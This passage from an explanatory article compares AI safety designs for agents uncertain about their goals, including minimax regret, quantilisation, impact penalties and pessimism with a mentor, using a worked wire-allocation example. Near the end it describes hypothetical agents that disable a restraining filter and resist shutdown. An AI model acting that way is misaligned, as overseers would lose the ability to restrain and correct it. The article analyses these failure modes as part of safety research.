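The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that *r̂* contains about *r*\*. On the right, ε is roughly the value of the world after a capable agent has pursued a random goal, and *d*ₖₗ measures how far apart the probabilities *V*† and ε are. *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If *p* is small, the designer has to describe many good outcomes, since most of them will turn out to be out of reach.

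For example, if *V*† = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer must supply at least four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. The second factor can reach terabytes only if ε is almost exactly zero. They did not measure ε or *p* for any real system.

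Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People can generalise, though. For example, someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one is bad too. A second theorem allows outcomes in the same group to share a value, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would still be impractically large in their coding example. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later research.

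More encouragingly, they also prove that, under a mild condition, for any limit on the number of bits there is a reward function and a level of restraint at which the agent does better than a policy chosen without any information. The restraint keeps the agent's choices close to such a policy, much as a quantiliser stays close to ordinary behaviour. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the right level. Letting the agent keep learning from feedback and questions while it works would also reduce the number of bits needed at the start, but the paper does not analyse that case.

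### What each design does with doubt

Some of these designs protect the agent's chance to learn later, while others only reduce the damage if the agent never learns. The table applies the designs to the wire example, using the figures above.

| Design | Keeps the option of learning later | Still asks questions | Loss if paperclips are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Not once it has divided all the wire | Yes, for up to 50 units | 50 |
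| Quantilisation, *q* = 0.1 | As far as ordinary behaviour does | Only if ordinary behaviour includes asking | 5 on average |
| Inverse reward design | Partly, by avoiding unfamiliar situations | Not in the 2017 version | 0, 50 or 100, depending on the reference point |
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes, if the penalty is strong enough | No, it leaves correction to the designers | 0 if λ is below 1, 100 if above |
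| Pessimism with a mentor | Yes, where losing it would be unprecedented | Yes, but less and less often | 50 alone, 30 if the mentor acts |

The agent that preserves other goals at λ above 1 still has all its wire when the designers correct it, so its loss of 100 is temporary if the correction comes in time. The minimax regret agent has 50 units of the right product but can't turn the other 50 back into wire. Waiting can therefore be better than compromising when a correction is likely to come soon, but it achieves nothing if none comes.

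All five designs also need the designers to get something right in advance. Minimax regret needs the right list of candidates and their scale, a quantiliser needs a good record of ordinary behaviour, and the others need a reference point, a harmless way of doing nothing, or a competent mentor. These may be easier to specify than a correct prior over human values, but they can still be wrong. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and past behaviour will mislead an agent if people have routinely done harm without noticing.

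An agent may also have a reason to remove its own restraints. Suppose designers leave the agent's goal as the mixture 0.6*p* + 0.4*s* and add a separate filter that forces it to divide its wire equally. With the filter, the agent expects 50. Without it, the agent would expect more than 50 from only 84 units of wire, so it would give up 16 units to disable the filter. The agent in the last section resists shutdown for the same reason once it has learned what people can teach it.

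An agent that uses minimax regret for every decision has no motive to remove that rule, because doing so could lead it to waste all its wire on the wrong product. Cohen and Hutter similarly prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic version of their agent never regards an unprecedented event as a useful step towards its goal. Disabling its pessimism should count as such an event if nobody has done it before. A quantiliser might rank a plan to build an unrestrained maximiser very highly, but with *q* = 0.1 it would choose such a plan at most ten times as often as ordinary people do.

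Designers may remove restraints that make an agent less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimise less strongly would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard, because it would restrict everything the agent plans and does. The paper also describes a narrower limit, which is to train the agent only on results within a short time horizon. The agent then has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes, and its performance on short tasks need not suffer.
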